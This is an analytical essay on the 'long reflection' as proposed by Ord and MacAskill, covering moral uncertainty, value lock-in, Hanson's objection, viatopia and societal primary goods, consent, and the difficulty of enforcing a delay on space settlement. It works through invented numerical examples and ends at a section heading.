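Bostrom's *Optimal timing for superintelligence* deliberately leaves out future generations. In the LessWrong discussion of the paper, a reply that appears to be Bostrom's adds that he would not endorse the person-affecting view all things considered. The reply suggests giving that view some of the seats in a "moral parliament", an imagined assembly in which each moral view has delegates in proportion to how plausible one finds it.

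This creates a difficulty for advocates of the long reflection. They ask people to take moral uncertainty seriously, and that includes uncertainty about person-affecting views. If one simply multiplies each view's plausibility by the stakes it implies, the vast number of possible future lives will probably outweigh the interests of the living. In a moral parliament, the delegates could bargain. Delegates for existing people might accept a long delay before settling the galaxies in exchange for a rapid effort to cure ageing, and delegates for future generations would give up very little by agreeing to that effort. The delegates for existing people would have much less reason to accept a long delay of superintelligence unless the cure arrived first.

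### Who would use the option

In his 2018 interview, MacAskill argued that moral uncertainty supports a long reflection and also makes it more important to prevent extinction in the next few centuries, because survivors can still work out what is right. In *Cause prioritization for downside-focused value systems* (last updated in 2021), Lukas Gloor objects to using this option value as a reason to prevent extinction.

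Gloor discusses downside-focused views, which in practice prioritise preventing very bad futures over bringing about very good ones. He compares a future in which life on Earth continues much as it is with one in which a civilisation spreads through space and creates suffering on an enormous scale. If each has a 10% chance of happening, turning the first future into a paradise would prevent far less suffering than reducing the chance of the second by a single percentage point. People with such views may therefore doubt that human survival is good, since only surviving civilisations can spread suffering to other stars.

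Supporters of the option value argument answer that humanity's survival keeps open the choice of whether to settle space. If a downside-focused view turns out to be correct, they argue, later generations will discover this and can decide not to settle, or to settle with great care.

Gloor thinks this answer helps only where people least need it. Careful, compassionate people who were willing to change course would avoid most bad futures anyway. The futures with the most suffering are likely to be those in which such people never gain control, or lose it after some process becomes irreversible, so nobody would use the option to stop.

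A made-up example shows how much this matters. Suppose that if humanity survives there is a one in ten chance that careful reflectors will control the future. Without the option to change course, they would cause one unit of suffering, and with it they would cause none. In the other nine cases, the people or machines in charge would cause 100 units and would never consider stopping. The expected suffering without the option is

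0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 100 = 90.1 units

Keeping the option open removes 0.1 units of suffering, or about 0.1% of the total. Better odds of careful reflection would raise that share, but the option would still not reduce suffering in the futures that contain most of it.

*The option value argument doesn't work when it's most needed* quotes Jan Brauner and Friederike Grosse-Holz, who reach a similar conclusion. They add that future people good enough to give up settling space for moral reasons would probably have settled it in a fairly good way. A commenter on the post doubts that even people who reflect carefully would choose well by downside-focused standards, since they might accept enormous suffering for the sake of enormous happiness, or endorse harsh retribution. The commenter imagines that machines whose only goal is to make paperclips pause for a long reflection on whether to make them green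 or blue. Keeping options open is less valuable to people who don't share the values of those who will get to choose.

Gloor concedes, for three reasons, that option value still makes preventing extinction more important, though "not by an overwhelming degree". First, some risk of bad outcomes would remain even after a long reflection, and survivors could reduce it. Second, later generations will know more, and might discover that the greater danger lies in failing to prevent suffering elsewhere in the universe, which only a surviving civilisation could do anything about. Third, if many people, after long reflection, come to favour creating very good futures, the future is probably better by those standards than it now appears, because they will be working towards such futures. Gloor accepts that option value becomes highly relevant for someone who already finds such views reasonably plausible,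 but denies that a little confidence in them is enough to make preventing extinction a top priority.

His objection weakens the case for delay itself much less. One reader of the later post complained that its title could lead people to think that keeping options open never works, when the post was about extinction. A downside-focused person can doubt that survival is good and still want a surviving civilisation to wait before it settles the stars. That person would not even see delay as a drawback, since suffering cannot spread to other galaxies while people stay at home. Gloor thinks that delays in settling space matter little compared with the quality of what follows, unless they last for millions of years. He also suggests that people with different values could agree to promote whatever they would come to support after long reflection. They would then have less reason to seek gains for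 their own side that leave everyone else worse off.

The objection counts against leaving moral questions until humanity is secure. Ord's idea of an existential catastrophe includes inescapable dystopias, so his plan would guard against some of the futures that worry Gloor. But Gloor also considers a vast civilisation in which 99% of people are very well off and 1% suffer greatly. Many people would call that future a success, and a plan aimed only at preserving humanity's potential might do nothing to prevent it. Someone who thinks suffering on that scale would be a disaster has good reason to work against it now, without waiting to see who will do the reflecting.

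## Which choices would wait and which would go ahead

People can delay irreversible choices only if they recognise them in time. Some are easy to recognise, such as sending spacecraft to galaxies from which nothing can return. Most are harder to recognise, because a change can be reversible in theory but not in practice, or can last a thousand years and then fade.

### What counts as lock-in

*AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) defines a feature of the world as locked in at a particular time if there is "notable uncertainty" about its long-run outcome before that time and significantly less afterwards, when only "a much smaller set of possibilities" still has any real chance of happening. Human extinction fits this definition. So would the departure of many independent groups into space in different directions, if it made worldwide coordination impossible forever.

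The three researchers worry most about global value lock-in. Before it happens, the most powerful people and institutions might come to hold many different values. Afterwards, they all hold values from a much narrower range and are very unlikely ever to adopt others.

In *The Precipice*, Ord describes lock-in as key aspects of a civilisation's future becoming "almost impossible to change". Finnveden and colleagues avoid this wording because it depends on who is supposed to be able to make the change. For example, a ruler might create a population that dislikes all reform. The people could reform their society but never would. This is lock-in under the uncertainty definition because the outcome has become predictable.

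They admit that their definition of lock-in does not distinguish a rash decision to make someone's current opinions permanent from the stability of a thoughtful society that is unlikely to change its mind because it has already considered the question carefully. By this definition, a successful long reflection would itself end in lock-in. Supporters of the long reflection therefore cannot want to prevent lock-in forever, only until people know enough.

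In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay for Forethought, which studies the transition to advanced AI, MacAskill calls this the best definition he knows of. But he thinks lock-in differs only in degree from other events with lasting effects, because nobody has specified how much uncertainty is "notable" or how far it has to fall. He prefers to look for events that could easily have gone differently, will probably have effects for a meaningful part of civilisation's lifetime, and change how good people should expect the distant future to be. One example is whether the United States or China dominates the world after superintelligence arrives. The system of government might change many times in either case, but which country dominated could still affect how well things go in the very long run.

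Reversibility is also "a question of degree", according to the forum post *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments*. It is useful to ask how much of an action's effect would remain if people came to regret it and changed their behaviour. Some effects fade on their own.

### The steps that MacAskill expects to last

Until now nobody has been able to control the distant future, because people die, cannot determine what their descendants will value, and cannot set up institutions that reliably carry out their wishes. MacAskill thinks new technology could remove these limits. He compares history to a roulette ball, which moves unpredictably while the wheel spins but always comes to rest. Besides constitutions that AI systems would enforce, he discusses four other steps that could have very lasting effects.

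**Settling space** could determine who owns most of the universe's resources. If a star system is much easier to defend than to conquer, whoever gets there first can keep it indefinitely. Under a finders-keepers rule, the groups most powerful when settlement began would stay powerful, while an auction would favour whoever was richest then. MacAskill thinks settlement could begin surprisingly soon after AI starts to accelerate technological progress. He estimates that sending small spacecraft to every star system in the Milky Way, and to the galaxies beyond, would probably take only minutes or hours of the sun's total energy output.

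**Immortality** could keep the same rulers in power for millions of years. MacAskill imagines Stalin uploading his mind in the 1950s and filling the army, the police and the Politburo with copies of himself. It is unclear how much death limits rulers now. Finnveden and colleagues report the economist Bryan Caplan's view that succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. But they also mention an analysis by the researcher Anders Sandberg indicating that ending ageing would keep the average dictator in power for only four more years. The economist Robin Hanson (2022), in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, objects that living forever doesn't keep anyone's values the same. Firms, cities and nations can last indefinitely, but their values often change greatly.

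**Designing new beings** would let one generation choose the values of the next. MacAskill expects most future beings to be AI systems whose makers can select their preferences, and he thinks parents could probably do the same for their children with advanced enough technology. A dictator who chose the population's preferences would not need secret police, because nobody would want to rebel. Even in a free society, moral progress may depend on young people doubting what their elders believe, and parents who could choose their children's moral views might end that doubt.

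**Strong self-modification** would let people choose their own future beliefs and desires. A religious zealot might remove their own ability to doubt, and social pressure might lead more moderate people to make their respectable opinions unshakeable. Some of these changes would be very hard to undo, because people who made themselves want to obey a teacher, and want to keep that desire, would have no motive to change back. This would matter for the distant future mainly if such people also held power for a very long time.

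MacAskill estimates, by judgment rather than calculation, that the variance in the value of the future will fall by about a third this century. Variance measures how widely the possible outcomes differ. Suppose the future will be either excellent or worthless, with even odds. For the expected variance to fall by a third, this century's events would have to move the chance of an excellent future to about 79% or about 21%, with each shift equally likely. MacAskill attributes most of the reduction to causes other than human extinction or AI taking control. If the estimate is about right, a reflection that began in 2100 would still have most of the future to decide, but people would already have settled a large part of it without reflecting.

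### Ord's rule

Ord's rule is that people should be confident enough in the broad shape of their aim before they take each bold and potentially irreversible step. It covers any action that "could plausibly lock in substantial aspects of our future trajectory". Meanwhile, people could go on with ordinary life, minor changes, and major changes they were already confident about.

Three of MacAskill's four steps are especially clear candidates for delay because they could affect the reflection itself. People who have made themselves unable to doubt their beliefs cannot reflect on them, and neither can a generation whose parents have chosen its moral views. Immortal rulers may never have to listen to anyone who disagrees.

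In *The Precipice*, Ord also considers the simpler principle of minimising lock-in to preserve humanity's options. He points out that this can be a reason to remove an option that threatens all the others, such as deliberately causing human extinction. But he thinks it might be better to delay people's ability to use such an option, or to require a large supermajority, in case they later discover a good reason to use it.

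### Hanson's objection and Ord's reply

In 2021 Hanson argued that nobody could prevent irreversible change for centuries without controlling much of ordinary life. People's actions, expectations and desires are correlated, so many small local choices push society in the same direction. Within a few decades, they often add up to a change so broad and deep that reversing it would be extremely hard, even if it was still possible in principle. Whole cities came to depend on cars, for example, without anyone having to decide that they should. Millions of people bought cars, governments built roads, families moved to suburbs, and after a few decades it was very hard to go back.

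Hanson thinks irreversible change of this kind is common. Stopping it would therefore require much stronger and more intrusive coordination than preventing a few disasters such as nuclear war or a pandemic. A treaty can limit weapons that only a few governments own, but preventing gradual change would mean interfering with everyday choices worldwide. Hanson concludes that this would require a world government, which he fears might never end. He allows that people might be able to slow change in a few areas for a limited time while they considered especially important decisions.

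In *Liberalism Forever*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) make a similar argument about economic growth. At 3% a year, the economy would be about 360 times larger after 200 years. They argue that people could spend a 200-year reflection preparing for such a change only if they first blocked it, which would mean stopping even modest growth. This is a problem for a reflection of a few centuries if it is meant to keep society as it is until people have finished thinking. It matters less for a much longer one, because growth that fast would have to stop early in the period whether or not anyone was reflecting. Over 10,000 years, 3% growth would multiply the economy by about 10¹²⁸, while the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms.

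In a 2026 comment on *The Long (Self-)Correction*, Ord replied to Hanson that it was "a straw man" to suppose that the long reflection would ban all new technologies and choices until people had proved them safe or finished reflecting. Neither Ord nor MacAskill had proposed that. They wanted to delay radical steps, such as building superintelligence or spreading through the galaxy, until people were sure that the risk was low or unavoidable, or had found a safer version. People would then adopt whatever they judged worthwhile.

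Ord is right that his book never proposed a general ban. His reply largely answers Goldstein and Salib, since most growth could continue. It also brings him closer to Hanson, who thought slowing a few kinds of change might be possible. They still disagree about how long such changes could be slowed, because Ord has thousands of years in mind.

But Ord's reply is about radical change, while Hanson's objection was about irreversible change. A rule against a few radical steps would be much easier to enforce, but it wouldn't prevent irreversible changes that happen gradually. One reader of Hanson's post suggested allowing changes that are very hard to reverse and forbidding only those that are impossible to reverse even in principle. That would permit too much, because everything short of extinction may be reversible in principle.

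Ord could answer Hanson better by using the definition of lock-in from *AGI and Lock-in*. Cities that depend on cars may be very hard to rebuild, but they are not lock-in under that definition, because they hardly narrow the range of what civilisation could be like in a million years. Ord could therefore agree with Hanson that irreversible change is common and still say that most of it is harmless to the reflection.

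Gradual changes in what people value would still be a problem, since they could affect the conclusions people reach. So would a series of small steps that together amount to a radical change. For example, people might hand over decisions to AI systems one at a time until humans no longer controlled anything important. Finnveden and colleagues think there may be no sharp moment at which values lock in, because a society could become steadily more stable while its leaders grew more confident in their views. Ord's rule is hard to apply to such a process, because there may be no single action to delay.

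Ord comes nearest to an answer in the same comment, where he says he would expect traps to develop slowly enough for people to learn about them and avoid them. Slow change leaves more time to respond, but it is also easier to miss. People tend to compare the present with their own youth rather than with the distant past, and the change may also have affected how they judge it. Even if they notice a harmful trend, they will need some way to stop it.

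MacAskill appears more willing than Ord to interfere with gradual change. In *What We Owe the Future*, as Hanson quotes it, he writes that to avoid locking in bad moral views, "an entirely laissez-faire approach would not be possible". Under such an approach, he argues, cultural evolution would determine how the future goes, and the ideologies that produced the greatest military power could suppress the rest.

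### Four test cases

Ord's rule would probably allow a first self-sufficient settlement on another planet, even though it would be a bold step. Radio signals reach Mars in less than half an hour, so settlers there could take part in the same conversation as everyone else. A few thousand people on Mars would not by themselves do much to narrow humanity's long-run possibilities. The greater concern is what they might do next, because people who don't depend on Earth can more easily ignore its decisions, including a decision not to send ships to other stars.

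The first settlers might also set a precedent for who owns what in space. Goldstein and Salib favour dividing space into medium-sized private holdings, even on a first-come basis, because trade can then move resources to whoever can use them best. Rockefeller and Carnegie had huge early advantages in oil and steel, but neither Standard Oil nor U.S. Steel dominates world markets today. MacAskill accepts that owners might trade star systems but expects the final distribution to depend heavily on the initial one. Standard Oil is a weak guide here because the American government could break it up, and nobody could do that to the owner of a star system that was almost impossible to attack. A settlement on Mars could therefore go ahead while permanent claims to other stars waited.

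Heritable genetic enhancement is harder to judge because its effects depend on how many people use it. One couple who edited an embryo would change very little, and their descendants could probably reverse the edit. But if most parents made similar edits for several generations, they would cause the kind of change that Hanson describes.

The purpose of the edits matters too. Ord's rule would allow edits that prevent a disease but delay edits that make children obedient or devout, because those could restrict what people come to value. The rule is less clear about edits that make people more intelligent or empathetic. MacAskill said in 2018 that both qualities look good on almost any moral view, and they might improve the reflection. But parents would have to decide what kind of empathy they wanted, and towards whom, which is partly a moral question.

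Delaying legal rights for digital minds could itself be harmful. If such minds can suffer, people could be wronging them for as long as they have no protection. Ord accepts in *The Precipice* that some ethical questions may be too urgent to leave until humanity has reached existential security, and this could be one of them. Protection from cruelty would give digital minds little power over anyone else, so it need not wait. Goldstein and Salib would go further by giving AI systems with their own goals a broader set of legal rights and duties, as an incentive to behave well.

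Voting rights are more dangerous. Goldstein and Salib warn that AI systems, which are cheap to copy, could quickly outnumber human voters if each had a vote. Anyone who could buy enough computing power could also create enough loyal voters to win elections. Granting these rights would be hard to reverse, because the new majority would have to give up its own votes. Ord's rule therefore gives a strong reason to delay voting rights. It may also be a reason not to create large numbers of digital minds, since people would have to choose between excluding them and sharing power with them.

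A slow change in family size is the hardest case for Ord's rule, because it results from millions of private choices and nobody decides on it. If each generation were three-quarters the size of the one before, a population of ten billion would fall to about 560 million after ten generations, or about 300 years. Differences between groups could have an even greater effect on the reflection. Suppose 1% of people belonged to a community that grew by 50% every generation, while the number of people outside it stayed the same. If the children kept their parents' way of life, the community would be a majority after twelve generations.

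Both changes might not be permanent, since birth rates can rise again and children often reject the way their parents live. But within a few centuries, the second change could transform who takes part in the reflection and what conclusions they are likely to accept. In the passages that Hanson quotes, MacAskill says that higher fertility does not show a society to be morally superior. He suggests international norms or laws to stop any one country from becoming too populous, much as competition law stops one company from dominating a market. Such rules would go well beyond delaying a few radical technologies, and they would not affect a fast-growing community spread across many countries. To limit that community's growth, governments would have to regulate how many children people have.

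## The value judgments that security already requires

Rules on how many children people may have would settle one contested moral question to keep others open. The same objection applies to the first phase of Ord's plan, when humanity is only trying to make itself safe.

1. An existential catastrophe is an event that permanently destroys humanity's potential.
2. What counts as humanity's potential depends on which futures are valuable.
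3. Humanity can be secure only if lasting constraints stop people from causing such catastrophes.
4. Every such constraint shuts out something that some moral view favours.
5. So humanity cannot become secure before making any choices about values.

If this is right, Ord's phases overlap, because people would have to answer some of the reflection's questions before it began. They would not necessarily have to settle all of ethics first. The strength of the objection depends on which choices people must make early and whether anyone could reverse them later.

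### What counts as potential

The first premise is Ord's definition, and his explanation of it supports the second. In *The Precipice*, he writes that losing our potential means "getting locked into a bad set of futures". Telling a bad set of futures from a good one requires some view about what is valuable.

In *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (2023), the philosopher Hilary Greaves looks for the best definition of the term. The simplest candidate is human extinction. Greaves refines this to the premature extinction of intelligent, sentient life that originated on Earth, so that descendants who evolved into another species or moved to another planet would count as survivors. This definition requires few value judgments, but it leaves out a permanent world tyranny and a permanent collapse into subsistence. To include them, Greaves counts any event at least about as bad as premature extinction.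 That works only if premature extinction would be enormously bad, which some people deny. Greaves also tentatively suggests that losing potential is best understood as losing expected value. People would then need some view about value, or at least some idea of how likely various views are to be correct, to identify an existential catastrophe.

In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2024) object to building values into the definition. They point out that Bostrom's definition covers a failure to reach technological maturity, roughly the greatest control over nature that is physically feasible. A humanity that lived sustainably and fairly for a billion years without major technological progress would therefore have suffered an existential catastrophe, just as if it had died in a nuclear war. They expect many people to find this hard to accept. They propose studying extinction and global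 catastrophe separately from the ethical questions of whether humanity should survive and what kind of society is best.

Their example counts more against Bostrom's definition than against Ord's, because Ord would not call it a catastrophe as long as those people could still have changed course. The proposed separation is useful up to a point, since researchers can estimate the chance that a war will kill everyone without first choosing a moral theory. But security is also a goal, so somebody has to decide which outcomes are worth spending money and restricting freedom to prevent.

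Two people could both use Ord's risk budget correctly and still disagree about whether a policy makes humanity safer. Suppose there is a 5% chance that humanity will die out early and a 2% chance that it will create a civilisation full of suffering. A new policy would cut the first risk to 1% but raise the second to 3%. Someone who counts both outcomes as catastrophes would see the total risk fall from 7% to 4%. Someone with a downside-focused view, who does not count extinction as a catastrophe, would see it rise from 2% to 3%.

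### Who the constraints would shut out

The third premise is true of only some dangers. Vaccines and food reserves make people safer without forbidding anything. But Ord attributes most of the risk to things people make, such as engineered diseases and advanced AI, and guarding against those means stopping some people from doing what they want for as long as the danger lasts.

The fourth premise is true but easy to satisfy, because one can invent a moral view that favours anything, including releasing a plague. Every law rules out something that some such view favours. The objection is serious only if the constraints rule out things that a significant number of thoughtful people value, and that varies a great deal from case to case.

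Some people think it would be better if humanity died out, for example because of the harm humans do to other animals. Ord cannot dismiss them by saying that only human interests count, because, as *Are existential risks just about humanity* notes, he does not mean his focus on humanity to exclude the value of animals or the environment. Still, a ban on weapons that could kill everyone would hardly affect supporters of *voluntary* extinction, which requires everyone's agreement. If everyone decided to stop having children, the ban would not prevent them. A real conflict would arise if governments pressed reluctant people to have children in order to keep the population above some safe minimum.

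People with downside-focused views would share much of Ord's list of catastrophes. Greaves expects that even people who doubt that extinction would be so bad will probably count a permanent totalitarian takeover as a catastrophe. Gloor's objection to relying on option value suggests that people with downside-focused views would want more constraints than Ord does, such as early limits on creating minds that can suffer. Someone who hopes to fill the galaxies with new minds might reject those limits.

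Members of a faith with fixed ends believe they already know what human life is for. They could support a ban on biological weapons as readily as anyone, and if they expect God to end the world, they need not worry that human safeguards will get in the way. Protection against lock-in is harder for them to accept. If security means that no creed may ever make its control of the world permanent, they must give up hope of securing their faith for all time, even if they believe that souls depend on it.

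The hardest case is a people who believe they have a duty to begin settling the stars now. Delay would lose only a small number of galaxies, which is a good answer to someone who wants the best total outcome but not to someone who thinks each generation owes the effort itself. A person who has promised to repay a debt today must still repay it today, even if the lender could easily wait. Ord could say that the ban on leaving belongs to the reflection rather than the first phase. But if settlers could seize much of the universe and build something terrible there, stopping them would be part of preventing an existential catastrophe. These people would then have to act against their consciences before the reflection started.

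### Commitments that people could undo

In the endnotes of *The Precipice*, Ord acknowledges the tension. He wants to minimise lock-in, but humanity has to lock in a commitment to avoid existential catastrophe to protect its potential. He answers that a few constraints can reduce lock-in overall, because a catastrophe would close off far more options than they do.

Ord also suggests making the commitment very difficult but not impossible to overturn, much as he would require delays and supermajorities for dangerous options rather than ban them. A strict version would hold every future century to a fixed risk budget. The softer version would work like a constitution, which people can amend, but only with great difficulty. Under it, supporters of voluntary extinction would have a lawful way to bring it about, though they would have to persuade nearly everyone else.

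This makes the commitment fairer to people who disagree with it, but each chance to repeal it by mistake also uses up some of the risk budget. Suppose that in any century there is a 1% chance that people wrongly repeal a vital safeguard. Over 10,000 years, the chance that they do so at least once is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

Now suppose that repeal requires two votes, a century apart. If the mistakes are independent, the chance of making both in any two consecutive centuries is 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.01%, and the chance of a mistaken repeal over 10,000 years falls to about 1%. But the mistakes are unlikely to be independent, since a movement that won the first vote could spend the next century teaching children to support it in the second. If winning the first vote gave it an even chance of winning the second, the risk over 10,000 years would be about 39%.

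The figures are invented, but they show that a delay works best if people's errors fade before it ends. They leave out the opposite danger, that the rules will block a change that ought to happen. If repeal takes two-thirds of the votes, slightly more than a third of the population can keep a bad rule in place indefinitely. People who want to settle the stars now object to the long delay itself, so a softer commitment offers them very little.

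In *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill calls the wider problem the "lock-in paradox": people need to "lock in some institutions and ideas" to prevent "a more thoroughgoing lock-in of values" (quoted in Persson and Savulescu, 2024, *On the prospects of longtermism*). *AGI and Lock-in* makes a similar point, that humane values and liberal democracy may themselves need some kinds of stability to survive.

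Persson and Savulescu interpret MacAskill as proposing to lock in tolerance, and they doubt this would work. A tolerant society allows intolerant attitudes to spread. Intolerant groups might eventually win a violent struggle and impose the permanent regime that tolerance was supposed to prevent.

One possible reply is that a society can let people hold and preach intolerant beliefs while stopping them from taking permanent control. Many constitutions try to do something like this. But somebody has to judge when a movement has become too dangerous. Hanson argues in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* that a central power strong enough to regulate competition between movements might itself become the source of lock-in.

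Goldstein and Salib would rely on institutions that keep power divided, such as regular elections, the separation of powers and individual rights. They argue that the scenarios for locking in values depend on one institution becoming dominant, and that no institution has ever been dominant in the required sense. Dividing power requires less agreement about the purpose of life than choosing an official set of values would, which makes it a better candidate for early commitment, although it is still a political choice. Reason's friendly review, *What We Owe the Future Is Liberalism*, connects MacAskill's call for a morally exploratory world with free speech, free markets, secure property rights and religious tolerance. Those institutions have many supporters, but some people who understand them well still oppose them.

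### Whether some goods are useful to everyone

In Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), MacAskill tries to find aims that people can share without agreeing on a final destination. A viatopia is a halfway stage from which society is likely to reach a future close to the best possible, even if nobody yet knows what that future would be like. He compares the idea to a teenager seeing the point of a good education without knowing what to do in life. The long reflection is one proposed form of viatopia.

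MacAskill takes his method from the philosopher John Rawls, who described "primary goods", such as health, freedom of thought and wealth, that rational people want whatever else they want. By analogy, "societal primary goods" would benefit a society whatever future its people were aiming for. MacAskill suggests five. Each can benefit people with very different aims, but each is also open to objection.

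| Societal primary good | Why most people would want it | Who might object |
|---|---|---|
| Material abundance | Nearly every project needs resources | People who value a simple life, or who fear what others will do with the resources |
| Scientific knowledge and technological capability | People can achieve more and better foresee the results | People who think new technology creates dangers faster than it removes them |
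| The ability to coordinate to avoid war and similar competition | War destroys things that all sides could have used | People who would have to live under a settlement they consider unjust |
| The ability to gain from trade | Each side can give up what it values less for what it values more | People who think that some things should never be for sale |
| Very low catastrophic risk | Almost any aim requires people to survive and stay free | People with a different list of catastrophes |

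Avoiding war probably comes closest to being useful on any view, since even people who agree about nothing else can usually find a settlement that each prefers to fighting. Low catastrophic risk, by contrast, assumes an answer to the question that the objection raises, because people first have to agree on what counts as a catastrophe.

The analogy with Rawls is weakest for abundance and technology. A person who does not care for money can usually give it away and be no worse off, but a society's wealth and technology are also available to people whose aims that person opposes. Someone who believes that the most powerful groups are likely to create suffering on an enormous scale would expect a worse future if every group became ten times as capable. Whether a societal primary good is useful to a particular person therefore depends partly on who will control it.

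MacAskill lists further conditions that would help a society steer towards the best futures. Such a society would keep many options open, help and encourage people to reflect on their values, and arrange collective discussion so that better arguments win over time. Its decision-making would help people achieve what they value, and it would be stable enough that nobody could easily overturn these arrangements. He does not call these conditions primary goods, and they are less neutral. Members of a fixed faith, for example, may not want anyone to encourage their children to reconsider it. The stability condition also brings back the lock-in paradox. MacAskill says the list is provisional and illustrative, so objections to particular items do not refute the general idea.

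Goldstein and Salib raise a problem for the idea itself. They quote MacAskill's more formal definition, on which a society is a viatopia if its expected value is at least half that of a guaranteed best feasible outcome. They imagine a small group of well-meaning people who could end democracy and seize power, with a 20% chance of creating a society worth 50% of the maximum. A liberal society would be certain to achieve 45%. If a failed coup is worth nothing, the expected values are

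Coup: 0.2 × 50% = 10%

Liberal society: 1 × 45% = 45%

Only the coup has any chance of producing a viatopia, yet it is a much worse choice. Goldstein and Salib are not sure which option MacAskill's approach recommends. A defender could reasonably reply that viatopia describes a good intermediate stage, and that nobody has to maximise the chance of reaching it regardless of the harm. But the definition is also hard to apply. To tell whether a society has reached half the value of the best feasible future, people must be able to compare the values of very different futures, at least roughly, which is much of what they hoped to work out after reaching viatopia.

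### People who do not want to explore

The philosopher Eric Schliesser (2023), in *On What We Owe the Future, part 6*, thinks MacAskill has not come to terms with how deeply people disagree. MacAskill wants to preserve a plurality of values and encourage those that are open-minded and "morally exploratory". Schliesser replies that preserving many values for people to explore is different from accepting that some people reject exploration. A society that accepted entrenched disagreement would have to tolerate at least people who are closed-minded or unwilling to take moral risks.

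Schliesser draws on *The Liberal Archipelago* (2003), in which the political theorist Chandran Kukathas argues that people's basic interest is in not having to help pursue ends they find repugnant. For Kukathas, this matters more than being able to choose their own ends. Schliesser needs only the weaker claim that being made to act against one's conscience is very bad. He suggests that many people might find MacAskill's views on human enhancement repugnant, for example, and predicts that they will respond with indignation and political resistance.

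MacAskill could accommodate part of this. Civilisation can explore moral questions without every community joining in, so a monastery or a strict religious town could keep its beliefs throughout the reflection. Such communities would also benefit from a rule against lock-in, because it would stop their rivals from abolishing them permanently. In a passage Schliesser quotes, MacAskill argues that if everyone could be sure nobody would lock in their values, they would have less reason to race for power.

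But leaving people alone would satisfy only those who want to be left alone. A community that believes it has a duty to convert the world, or to leave for the stars, could not fulfil that duty. Even a monastery might have to pay for the safeguards and submit to inspections. The first phase would therefore subject some people to the kind of compulsion that worries Schliesser.

Schliesser also thinks MacAskill and the movement around him are "presuming to act as humanity's (partial) legislator without receiving authority or consent". He praises MacAskill's good intentions and does not accuse him of proposing anything illegal.

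Cremer and Kemp make a similar complaint about the field that studies existential risk. They argue that its most influential work combines transhumanism, total utilitarianism and strong longtermism. Transhumanists see value in moving beyond present human nature. Total utilitarians want to maximise the total wellbeing of everyone who ever lives. Strong longtermists hold that people may be obliged to choose whatever is best for the distant future. In one survey that Cremer and Kemp cite, fewer than a quarter of philosophers favoured consequentialism, the broad family of views that includes utilitarianism. In a 2007 survey of 760 members of a transhumanist association, 90% of respondents were men. Cremer and Kemp want a wider range of people to decide which risks are worth taking, through public deliberation as well as surveys.

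This evidence shows that few people share the whole outlook, but its practical aims may have wider support, since a person can reject all three doctrines and still want governments to prevent a nuclear war. The complaint is much stronger against constraints that follow from more contested values, such as a ban on leaving the Solar System or a requirement to keep developing technology.

MacAskill has so far only argued for his proposal, and he does not need humanity's consent to do that. The consent of living people would matter once somebody tried to carry out the plan. A vote could provide some of it, but the majority might lock in its own values and would still have to decide how to treat those who voted no. Nobody can obtain the consent of people who do not yet exist, whether humanity adopts the plan or carries on as it is.

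### Whether humanity must improve before it can be secure

Wei Dai objects to the order of Ord's phases in a comment on his own post, *The Long (Self-)Correction*. Dai thinks humanity is too flawed to be secure at the start and could become secure only after largely correcting its flaws. Even if people had removed every other danger, the reflection could settle early into a pattern of thought that led permanently to the wrong destination. People could also become overconfident and stop too soon. Dai points out that both would count as existential catastrophes under Ord's definition.

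Let e be the total chance of a catastrophe from other causes, and m the chance that the reflection goes permanently wrong if humanity survives the rest. The total risk is then

1 − (1 − e)(1 − m)

If e is 1% and m is 30%, the total is about 31%. Removing all the other dangers would lower it only to 30%. To make the future safe, people would have to lower m. On Dai's account, they could do that only by getting better at thinking about values, which is a large part of what the reflection is for.

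Ord replied that Dai could well be right about such traps. He admitted that eliminating all the traps before reflecting is "a simplification", but thought this order "roughly right" because people should deal with the current emergencies and build good defences before they reflect. He was also less worried that a bad start would doom the process, because he did not want to give it a formal structure. He noted that philosophy made progress over the last three thousand years without one.

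That record is some comfort, but nobody in those three thousand years had the power to make a mistaken philosophy permanent everywhere. Informality also protects against only some of Dai's traps. People can't get stuck in a badly designed official procedure if there isn't one, but they can still all become convinced of the same mistake.

Dai's order can't be taken too literally either. If the correction took 10,000 years and the risk from other causes stayed at 1% a century, humanity would probably not survive long enough to finish it. People would need a good deal of protection before they had corrected themselves, which Dai doesn't deny. Ord and Dai mainly disagree about when humanity could call itself secure. Ord's concession implies that his first phase would protect people from the dangers they already know about, but that some risk would remain until the reflection was well under way.

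Persson and Savulescu share Dai's doubts about people as they are now. They argue that people favour themselves and those close to them, and that causing harm is much easier than doing good. They conclude that safeguarding the future requires moral enhancement, including by biological means. This would make the original objection stronger, because somebody would have to decide which moral dispositions to enhance before humanity had worked out which were best. Ord's rule would be a reason to delay such enhancement.

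Dai's proposal is more cautious, but it also depends on some standard for what counts as a flaw. One commenter asked how anyone would know when humans were safe. Another suggested the easier target of preventing mistakes that nobody could correct and leaving the rest to trial and error. That would require fewer judgments about what people ought to be like. It would also address one of Dai's two dangers, stopping too soon, fairly well, because stopping would not be a catastrophe if people could resume the reflection later. They could try to ensure this by requiring a long delay and a large majority before anyone took an irreversible step, but someone would have to enforce that rule when people felt most certain they no longer needed it.

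## Who would enforce the delay and how it could end

A delay in settling the stars lasts only as long as every group able to leave stays at home. In his Forethought essay on lasting effects, MacAskill imagines small spacecraft carrying an AI and tiny robots, which would build an industrial base at their destination and then a radio telescope array to receive further instructions. Nobody could easily catch such a craft. If it left at 99% of the speed of light and the authorities noticed a year later, it would travel about 99 light years before even a radio signal could overtake it. The authorities would have to stop it before launch, which means watching for preparations.

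The delay is harder to enforce when more groups could leave it. Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), notes that when many actors can each take a step alone, the chance that one of them will take it approaches certainty as their number grows. This can happen even if they all mean well and share the same goals, because they may judge the evidence differently, and the one who most underrates the danger may go ahead.

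Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 100 groups could each end the delay, and that each has a 0.1% chance of doing so in any century. The chance that the delay lasts 10,000 years is

0.999^(100 × 100) ≈ 0.0045%

or about one in 22,000. For a 90% chance of lasting that long, each group's chance of defecting would have to be about one in 95,000 per century. Real decisions would not be independent, and a rumour that one group was preparing to leave might send the others racing after it. An enforcer could reduce the number of groups able to leave, or make their attempts much less likely to succeed.

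### Ord's bare minimum

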